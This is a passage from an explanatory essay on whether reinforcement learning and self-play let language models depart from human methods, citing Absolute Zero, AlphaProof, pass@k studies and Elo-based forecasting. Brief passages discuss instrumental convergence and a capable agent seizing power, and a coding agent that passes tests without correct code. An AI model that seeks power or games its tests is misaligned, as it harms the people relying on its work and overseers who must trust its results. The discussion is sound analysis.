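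Finally, most language-model agents lack an opponent that improves as they do. They practise on tasks that developers have prepared in advance, and as an agent improves, more of these tasks become too easy to teach it anything. Developers can add harder tasks or have the model write its own.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to set programming tasks and to solve them. This is self-play in the strict sense. The self-play starts from one program that returns its input. The model writes new programs and inputs, and Python runs them to find the correct outputs and reject programs that fail.

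The solver gets three kinds of task based on these programs. One program might double every number in a list and add up the results. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3] and has to predict the output, 12. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 12 and has to find an input that produces it. Both [1, 2, 3] and [6] would be correct. In an induction task, it sees a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

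The solver's reward depends on whether it is right. The model also earns a reward for setting each task, based on how often it solves the task in several attempts:

reward for setting a task = 1 − success rate, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a task the model solves four times and 0.875 for one it solves only once.

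The method worked well without any tasks written by people. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on programming. But the "zero" in the name refers only to the training after the base model. The gains also depended on the base model. Across programming and mathematics, the average rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion, but by only 3.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, Llama. The problem-solving habits that Zhao and colleagues report, such as listing possibilities and trial and error, are also familiar human ones.

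When a tool like Python can't check the answers, the model that judges them has to improve too. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed judge can only teach a model the distinctions it already makes. They trained a judge alongside one model that set tasks and another that solved them. The judge learned from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For instance, it learned to prefer an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks over one written in one go. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while earlier methods got worse after two. This is still far short of AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of self-play. All the models were first trained on human text, and the preference for splitting a problem into parts builds a human method into the judge's training.

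### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, is the closest link between AlphaZero and language models. Silver and Sutton gave it as an example of a system that reasons differently from people, but *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a large human contribution at almost every stage.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language. A position consists of the facts and assumptions the program can use and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that might simplify an equation or split the goal into cases. The program loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs.

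The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. It then trained in a loop like AlphaZero's, in which it guided a tree search for proofs and learned from the ones the search found. Even during this stage, a tenth of each training batch came from the human proofs.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can reach every problem. DeepMind therefore took about a million problems in ordinary language and used a language model to translate them into about 80 million formal ones. A bad translation could still be useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

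AlphaProof's search uses nearly the same rule as AlphaZero's to decide what to try next. However, a Go program can consider every legal move, whereas a tactic can be almost any piece of text, so AlphaProof's network suggests a limited number of tactics and the search chooses among them. The network suggests more tactics at positions the search visits often, which gives unusual tactics more chances there than GRPO would. The search still cannot try a tactic that the network never suggests.

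For the hardest problems, a language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original before it answers. On past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips. With the equivalent of 500 days of this training on one chip for each problem, it solved 58.3%. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on each. One of them was the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved.

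The variants are based largely on classical human heuristics for solving problems. Researchers gave the language model examples of these heuristics, such as trying a simpler case, generalising the problem or looking for an analogy. Someone who knew them could predict many of the variants AlphaProof would practise on, but the proof it found might still surprise them.

### Whether long training wears away the human start

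The main reply to this view is that a model that starts by imitating people can still learn methods people don't use. AlphaGo was first trained to imitate human players, yet it played move 37 against Lee Sedol, a move few of them would have chosen. A new strategy may combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way, and each round of training changes what the model is likely to try in the next.

Suppose a strategy takes ten steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 0.1. It would complete the whole sequence about once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare for training to reinforce. But if practice on easier tasks raised the probability of each step to 0.5, the full sequence would appear about once in a thousand attempts, and training could then reinforce it. This works only if the individual steps already earn rewards on other tasks, so a strategy whose steps are useless until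 all ten are in place would remain too rare to reinforce.

Training does little to keep a model close to its human starting point. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this penalty was small, and the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not limit how far it could eventually move from the original. Xiaomi's training formula has no such penalty.

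DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed some signs of drifting from human methods. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When Guo and colleagues trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the model perform slightly worse, so mixing languages may have helped it somewhat. But mixing languages is a change in how the model writes, and it could be using ordinary methods in both languages.

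Guo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1 thousands of examples of human-style reasoning before reinforcement learning. If such examples limit a model, R1 should have been weaker than R1-Zero. It scored slightly higher on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) but much lower on a Chinese school olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The two models differed in other parts of their training, so these scores don't show whether human examples limit a model.

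Current agents may not have trained for long enough to drift far from human methods. Xiaomi's timeline for its models covers 30 rounds of reinforcement learning at about 3 billion tokens each. The total is roughly 100 billion tokens, or a third of one percent of the larger model's pre-training data. Token counts are only a rough guide to how much a model has changed, because reinforcement learning concentrates on the model's own successes and failures and can change its behaviour a lot with little data. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that trained agents solve more tasks than their base models even when both get many attempts. This suggests that training can do more than make existing successes more frequent, though an agent could also solve more tasks by combining human methods more reliably.

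## The view that results can be predicted when moves cannot

An observer may be able to predict what an agent will achieve without knowing whether it will use human methods. For example, someone playing chess against a much better player can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict their opponent's next move.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting moves when he tried to write about a character more intelligent than any human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers can't extrapolate beyond their own intelligence.

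Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, added the claim that results can be predicted when moves cannot. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is better than another grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move he himself can find. He would therefore guess the same move for both, and his belief that Kasparov is better would show only in his forecast of who will win.

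Yudkowsky compares predicting an agent's results without predicting its moves to getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but still expects to arrive, and would expect the same from any starting point. The passenger must know, however, that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. For an AI agent, the equivalents are its goal, its skill and its knowledge of its surroundings.

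### Why a weaker player can't predict every move

Anyone who could predict a stronger player's move in every position could make the same moves and play at least as well. A weaker player doesn't play that well, so they can't predict all of the stronger player's moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this conclusion to fields too complicated for perfect play, and to predictors working without a machine's help.

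The conclusion is also limited, because it only rules out predicting every move. If a predictor correctly predicts 95% of a stronger player's moves, and its misses are independent, it will get every move right in a 40-move game only about 13% of the time. On average it will miss two moves, and those may well be the ones that decide the game.

A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could find the exact moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, by working through its program with pen and paper. This is true in principle, but even if a person could evaluate one position a minute without sleeping, they would need about six weeks to get through the 60,000 positions that AlphaZero examined in a second.

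Running a copy of the system on the same position is a much faster way to find its move. The copy needs exactly the same input as the original, and it can't determine the next move of a program that chooses at random, like Ataraxos. This method is consistent with the argument from chess, because the copy's owner can also play as well as the system by making the moves the copy makes. The argument applies only to what a predictor can work out unaided in a limited time, whereas *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result.

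The argument doesn't apply to very simple tasks. No agent can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe or the Tower of Hanoi, because people already know how to play both perfectly.

### Surprising moves and random moves

A random player is unpredictable too, so unpredictable moves are no evidence of skill. *Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes a skilled player from a random one using an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In every position, an observer gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore always the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

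Suppose that on each turn the observer assigns a total probability of 2% to moves that look disastrous. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one such move, which will usually be as bad as it looks. If Deep Blue makes one, it has probably found something that the observer missed. Seeing such a move should therefore make the observer more confident that Deep Blue will win, but less confident that RandomBlue will.

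To make this inference, an observer must already have good evidence of the player's skill. Anyone who doubted that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee Sedol could reasonably have thought move 37 was a mistake.

### What a rating predicts

The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, turns evidence of skill into a forecast. If A and B are the ratings of two players, the first player's expected score per game is:

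expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. Smaller leads give less certain forecasts:

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 61% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Over 100 games, a score of 91% could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The rating doesn't distinguish between these, and it can't be used to predict the next move. AlphaZero hardly ever lost to Stockfish, but it drew so many of their games that its score was about 57%, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 52 points.

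Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that Elo assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three will end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even match between rock and paper, even though paper always wins. A rating based on one group of opponents can therefore give badly wrong predictions for games against a new opponent with an unusual style.

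### How strength grows with computing power

Ratings are calculated from past games, so a system that hasn't been trained yet can't have one. But if strength rises in a regular pattern with the computing power used in training, developers can estimate a large system's strength from the strength of smaller ones.

Jones tested this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points. A doubling therefore added about 150 points, which the Elo formula converts to an expected score of 70%, though Jones puts it at roughly two thirds. The pattern on small boards also predicted that on larger ones well.

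Jones notes that a very simple model gives almost the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against an opponent's one will have the highest of the three two thirds of the time. Jones accepts that the match may be a coincidence, but the model shows how someone could forecast the results of Hex games fairly accurately without knowing how to play.

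*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. The pattern doesn't hold in every game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a board game played with seeds, strength rose with network size and then fell, so a forecast based on the smaller networks would have overestimated the largest. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The largest networks became better at these positions and worse at early ones, which matter more.

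The most direct test of such forecasts is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings, they had every agent play the same 1,024 versions of a game and counted the higher score on each version as a win. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents trained with up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, then compared its forecasts with the ratings of agents trained with 10 and 100 times as many.

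| Game | Computing power beyond the fitted range | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the computing power, both agents fell about 80 rating points short of the forecast. A gap of that size gives the stronger player an expected score of 61%, instead of the 50% of an even match, so the forecasts were useful but not exact. Forecasts of the agents' average game score were much worse, so how predictable a result is depends partly on the measure used.

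The Craftax agents also changed strategy as training increased. With 10¹⁴ operations, they progressed mainly by getting better at fighting enemies. With three times as many, they had learned to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward, and had started avoiding fights. An observer could not have inferred this change from a rising rating.

### Subgoals that many goals share

An observer can sometimes predict some of the steps an agent will take without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as gaining energy, money or computing power.

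Suppose a corridor forks, with one room down the left branch and nine down the right. An observer who knows only that an agent is heading for one of the ten rooms, each equally likely, should give a 90% chance that it will turn right. Getting money or computing power is like turning right, because both are useful for many different goals. This is one reason some researchers worry that a very capable agent with the wrong goal would try to seize power, whatever that goal was.

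The 90% figure depends on every room being equally likely, but training doesn't pick an agent's goals at random. Gathering resources also takes time. An agent with an hour to fix one bug gains little from spending half of it acquiring more computers.

Chess shows how hard it can be to apply the idea to a particular case. AlphaZero regularly sacrificed pieces to restrict its opponent, though an observer might expect a strong program to keep them because they are useful for almost any plan. One could explain the sacrifices afterwards as exchanging one resource for another, but that wouldn't have predicted them.

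### Unknown goals and equally good solutions

Forecasting a result from an agent's skill usually requires knowing its goal. In a game, the rules define what counts as winning. Outside games, developers know what they rewarded, but this may differ from what they intended or from what the agent learned to pursue. Inferring the goal from past behaviour, as a defender of the argument might suggest, gives reliable forecasts only while the possible goals lead to the same behaviour. For example, a coding agent that has always passed its tests by writing correct programs might be aiming to write correct programs or only to pass the tests. Developers can't tell which from its record until it meets a task where it could pass the tests without a correct program.

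Another objection is that many solutions may be equally good. The forecast "Kasparov wins" is consistent with a vast number of final positions. This hardly matters in chess, where all wins count the same. It matters more for a coding agent, because a program that passes its tests may still be insecure or hard to read. Similarly, someone could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would find a proof about fluid flow without predicting that mathematicians would struggle to understand it. A forecaster can predict a more specific result, such as a readable proof, but the agent's skill makes that result likely only if readability is part of its goal.

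### Whether models fail consistently

The airport forecast also assumes that the driver will keep heading for the airport. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent language models are when they fail. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures follow no consistent pattern.

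Suppose two coding agents each attempt a task 30 times, and ten tests check every attempt. Agent A always fails the same test and passes the other nine. Agent B fails each of the ten tests in three of the 30 attempts. Both fail 10% of the tests overall. Agent A's results never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0. For agent B, bias² is 0.1², or 0.01, and variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. From these attempts, an observer could predict which test agent A would fail next, but only roughly how many tests agent B would fail.

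Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question in tests of science and general knowledge, and 30 attempts at each of 500 real programming tasks. They also asked the models about topics such as being shut down.

Across all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To test whether this was only because harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both. They found the same pattern when they split the programming attempts by number of actions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of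 reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, whichever model is answering. Even if that is the cause, an observer who sees an unusually long transcript should still be less sure which mistake to expect.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. In a separate survey, people judged more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent, but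 there were only 11 raters. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it can rise as an agent improves. For a single test that an agent fails with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p, so error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is the pass rate. An agent that improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 80% therefore goes from 0.2 to 0.8. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM similarly objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications for advanced AI, but they defended the finding about longer reasoning. One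 reader added that the best strategy in some games is random, so variation isn't always a fault.

The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that success can be predicted. As models improve, an observer can be more confident that they will succeed at a given task, but on the hardest tasks it may get no easier to predict how they will fail. Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, so a group of 32 had about a thirty-second of the variance of one answer. Averaging is much harder for an agent whose actions have lasting effects, because it can't repeat an action like deleting a customer's files and average the results.

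## Whether reinforcement learning builds new strategies or selects old ones

Suppose a language model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It usually adds them one at a time, but once in a thousand attempts it pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each sum to 101, for a total of 5,050. If reinforcement learning gets the model to use pairs nearly every time, training has selected a strategy the model already had.

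Training could also combine old steps into a new strategy. To add the multiples of 7 from 7 to 700, a model can factor out the 7 and then add the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs that each sum to 101, which gives 7 × 5,050 = 35,350. It might have used each step before, but never both in one solution. To invent a strategy, the model would have to produce a step that it could not previously produce on any problem.

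The view that language models keep to human methods assumes that reinforcement learning mostly selects strategies the model already had. If training often combines old strategies or invents new ones, a model that starts from human text could depart from human methods. In all three cases, a model that used to fail now succeeds, so researchers can only tell them apart by finding out what the model could do before training.

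### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers use it because accuracy on a single attempt hides rare successes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.1%, as in the pairing example, about 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts contain at least one success, compared with 64% of batches of 1,024. A researcher who gave the base model 16 attempts would probably conclude that it could not pair numbers, and would mistake pairing for a new ability when it appeared after training.

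In practice, researchers collect a larger number of attempts, n, count the right ones, c, and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 256 attempts are right, pass@16 for that problem is about 12%. Calculating pass@16 from 256 attempts gives a steadier estimate than running 16 attempts once.

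Guessing can inflate scores when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time, and would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck.

Pass@k also counts the problems a model solves without showing which strategies it used. The score can stay the same when a trained model solves the same problems by a completely different method, and it can rise when the model only uses an old method more carefully. The test is therefore most informative when someone also reads the solutions.

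### Evidence that training selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on one attempt. Given tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained ones caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. One training run shows the pattern developing on 821 competition-level problems that the model had not practised on:

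| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

To check whether the models had guessed their right answers, the researchers read the reasoning behind those answers on the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that, of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four others.

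Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Their evidence that training adds little when models get many attempts at each problem is stronger than their evidence that it takes much away. When they compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of the trained models scored very slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. On part of a programming test, a trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

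Imitating a stronger model did improve results at every k. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. So a small model can learn to do more than its base version can, and the limit on reinforcement learning seems to come from the model learning only from its own attempts.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school-level problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after training. They then let the base model answer each one 64 times with some randomness. It solved 23.5% of them on one attempt, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. Correct solutions weren't rare even before training, but the problems were easy, so the result is weak evidence about what happens at the edge of a model's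 ability.

In a second model, much of the early gain came from presentation. Training raised the share of answers that were both right and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The researchers then identified the patterns of network activity that training had strengthened, which mostly had to do with layout and the start of new steps. Adding these patterns to the untrained model had a similar effect. But after the first plateau, another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

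### Borrowing a few words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in the text the improvement occurs. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model generated the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions.

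| Method | Solved in one attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often started calculating at once. Making the base model start with the single word "Alright" recovered a third of the gain from training. The word probably leads the base model into a more careful way of working that it already had, which would make this part of the gain a case of selection.

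The rest is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues tried to copy the trained model's habit of writing "Wait" by inserting the word with a fixed rule, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. The trained model used the word where a check was needed, but the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than words like "Wait".

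The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent amounts to around 250 borrowed tokens in each. At each of those places the base model gave a different token a higher probability, so it would have chosen the trained model's token less than half the time. Its chance of making all 250 choices is below one in 10⁷⁵. This is not its chance of solving the problem, because many of the choices probably made no difference and other routes lead to the same answer. But a trained model could make only choices that its base version might also make, and still produce a long solution that the base version would almost certainly never write.

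With 256 attempts, the base and trained models tied at about 61%, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest, but the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices therefore had some value that its own pass@256 did not show, perhaps because the mixture kept more of the base model's variety. The researchers say this doesn't establish that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

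### Longer training and self-play

The best-known evidence on the other side came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project at Nvidia. Its developers argued that most training runs stop too soon, and that a longer run could teach a model to solve problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. They used GRPO with several additions meant to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model.

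In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the ProRL models question by question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The team gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

Selection is very clear on some puzzles. In graph colouring, a solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. On one hard set of these puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 96% in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On another set, with 20 points per puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% in one attempt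 and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

Chance accounts for some of these gains and losses. Suppose both models solve a question with probability 0.1% per attempt. With 1,024 attempts each, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model succeeds and the same chance that only the starting model does. Chance alone should therefore produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why the losses were more than three times as common, but it could explain much of the 48 gains. The graph-colouring result is more convincing because it holds across a set of similar puzzles.

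Self-play might do better, since the model can keep setting itself harder tasks. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this on base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using Absolute Zero, a method in which one model sets programming tasks and solves them. Self-play improved results when the models had few attempts at each problem (small k). With many attempts (large k), the base models did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tasks became harder during training, so easy practice tasks alone don't explain these results. The results don't clearly show that self-play extended or reduced what the models could solve.

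Chae and colleagues add a formal argument that self-play can't reach solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out very little because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero.

### A task in which every step can be checked

Nobody knows everything in an ordinary language model's training text, so a strategy that looks new may already have appeared there. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

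The language has 20 letters, and its rules allow each letter to expand into one or more short strings. If b can expand into dff, then dff can also contract back into b. The model first learned from random chains of single steps, some expanding and some contracting. The main task gives it a long string to contract to a single letter. It earns a reward if its steps are in the right format and it ends on the right letter, even if the steps in between break the rules.

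Each answer can contain at most 256 tokens. The usual solution, made up of single steps, fits within this limit only on the easiest of five levels, because each higher level adds a step. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems on the first level, 18.75% on the second, 6.25% on the third and none on the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on only the first three levels, the model could reliably solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

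Each level had 16 test problems, and the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at every problem on the two hardest levels, for a total of 32,768 failures. Its average chance of success on those levels was therefore very likely below one in 10,000. This is much stronger evidence than 1,024 failures on a single problem, which are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 0.3%.

Because the rules are known, the researchers could classify every step. Early in training, the model mostly got better at single contractions. After about 5,000 rounds, it began to merge contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model could go straight from bae to a. By about round 12,500, merged steps were more common than single ones. Later, the model also learned to make two separate contractions at once. It kept reusing many of the shortcuts it had found, so they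 were not just accidents.

The earlier training had contained no shortcuts of this kind, so they were new to the model. This is a fairly clear case of combining, since every valid shortcut is equivalent to a series of steps the model already knew. People also learn this way. The person Anzai and Simon watched solving the Tower of Hanoi came to treat stacks of discs as single units.

The base model failed partly because its usual method didn't fit within the length limit. With more room, it might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. The result therefore shows that training taught the model a shorter method, but not that it let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

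### Why imitating successes was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by a simpler method, in which it learned to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and the gap between the two methods was largest on the hardest problems. The copy tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules.

An answer can contain an invalid step and still end on the right letter. Imitation then copies the whole answer, bad step included. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, and whether it makes a particular kind of step more likely depends roughly on this difference:

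share of successful attempts with the step − share of failed attempts with the step

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. An invalid step appears in two of the successes (50%) and three of the failures (75%), a difference of −25 points, so GRPO makes the step less likely. A valid shortcut appears in three successes and one failure, a difference of +50 points, so GRPO makes it more likely. Imitation makes both more likely because it uses only the successes.

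The model also needed practice at several contractions in a row before reinforcement learning could compress them. When the early training contained fewer contractions in a row, shortcuts appeared late or hardly at all. The researchers tried raising the total number of contractions without making them follow one another as often, but this did not help much.

### The test with Qwen3-4B

To see whether this happens in a model trained on human text, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless symbols, then gave the model worked examples that removed one operation at a time.

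Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to simplify one operation at a time within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits within 16 attempts, including 27 of the 40 easiest and 4 of the 40 hardest. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

The circuits the model practised on required two of the shortcuts. One uses "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Any input combined with itself this way gives false, so the model can delete that part of the circuit in one step. The model applied both shortcuts correctly in all 42 new circuits where they came up. It also applied a related shortcut, which it had never needed in training, correctly in seven of nine circuits. But it failed in all 11 circuits that tested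 a differently structured shortcut, which reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X.

So the model extended what it had learned only to closely related cases. The evidence that reinforcement learning built a new strategy is also weaker here than in the artificial language. Qwen3-4B's earlier training data almost certainly included logic, so once the model had inferred what the symbols meant, it may have used simplifications it had already learned under their usual names.

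### What earlier training has to supply

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model had seen before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 10 and have scrambled names. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end.

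The researchers showed one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and a third a random mixture of the two. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

| Solutions shown beforehand | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

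Within about 40 steps, the third model learned to match the strategy to the problem. The other two got better at the strategy they already had, where there was room to improve, but never learned the other, even though forward and backward reasoning are both simple.

Reinforcement learning also improved the model's ability to combine skills only when the model had already seen examples of them combined. The researchers linked short problems into longer ones, so that each answer fed into the next problem. If the model had seen examples with two linked parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to three to five parts, but it brought no improvement if the model had seen only separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and others, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately.

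Abdulsalam and colleagues' result may help explain the conflict. Their model learned to merge steps without having seen merged steps, but it had seen many steps in a row. A model seems to need some experience of putting the parts together, and researchers' models may differ in how much they already have. The arithmetic experiments also ran for only 500 to 1,000 training steps, many fewer than the 5,000 rounds it took for merged steps to start spreading in the artificial language.

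### How the results fit together

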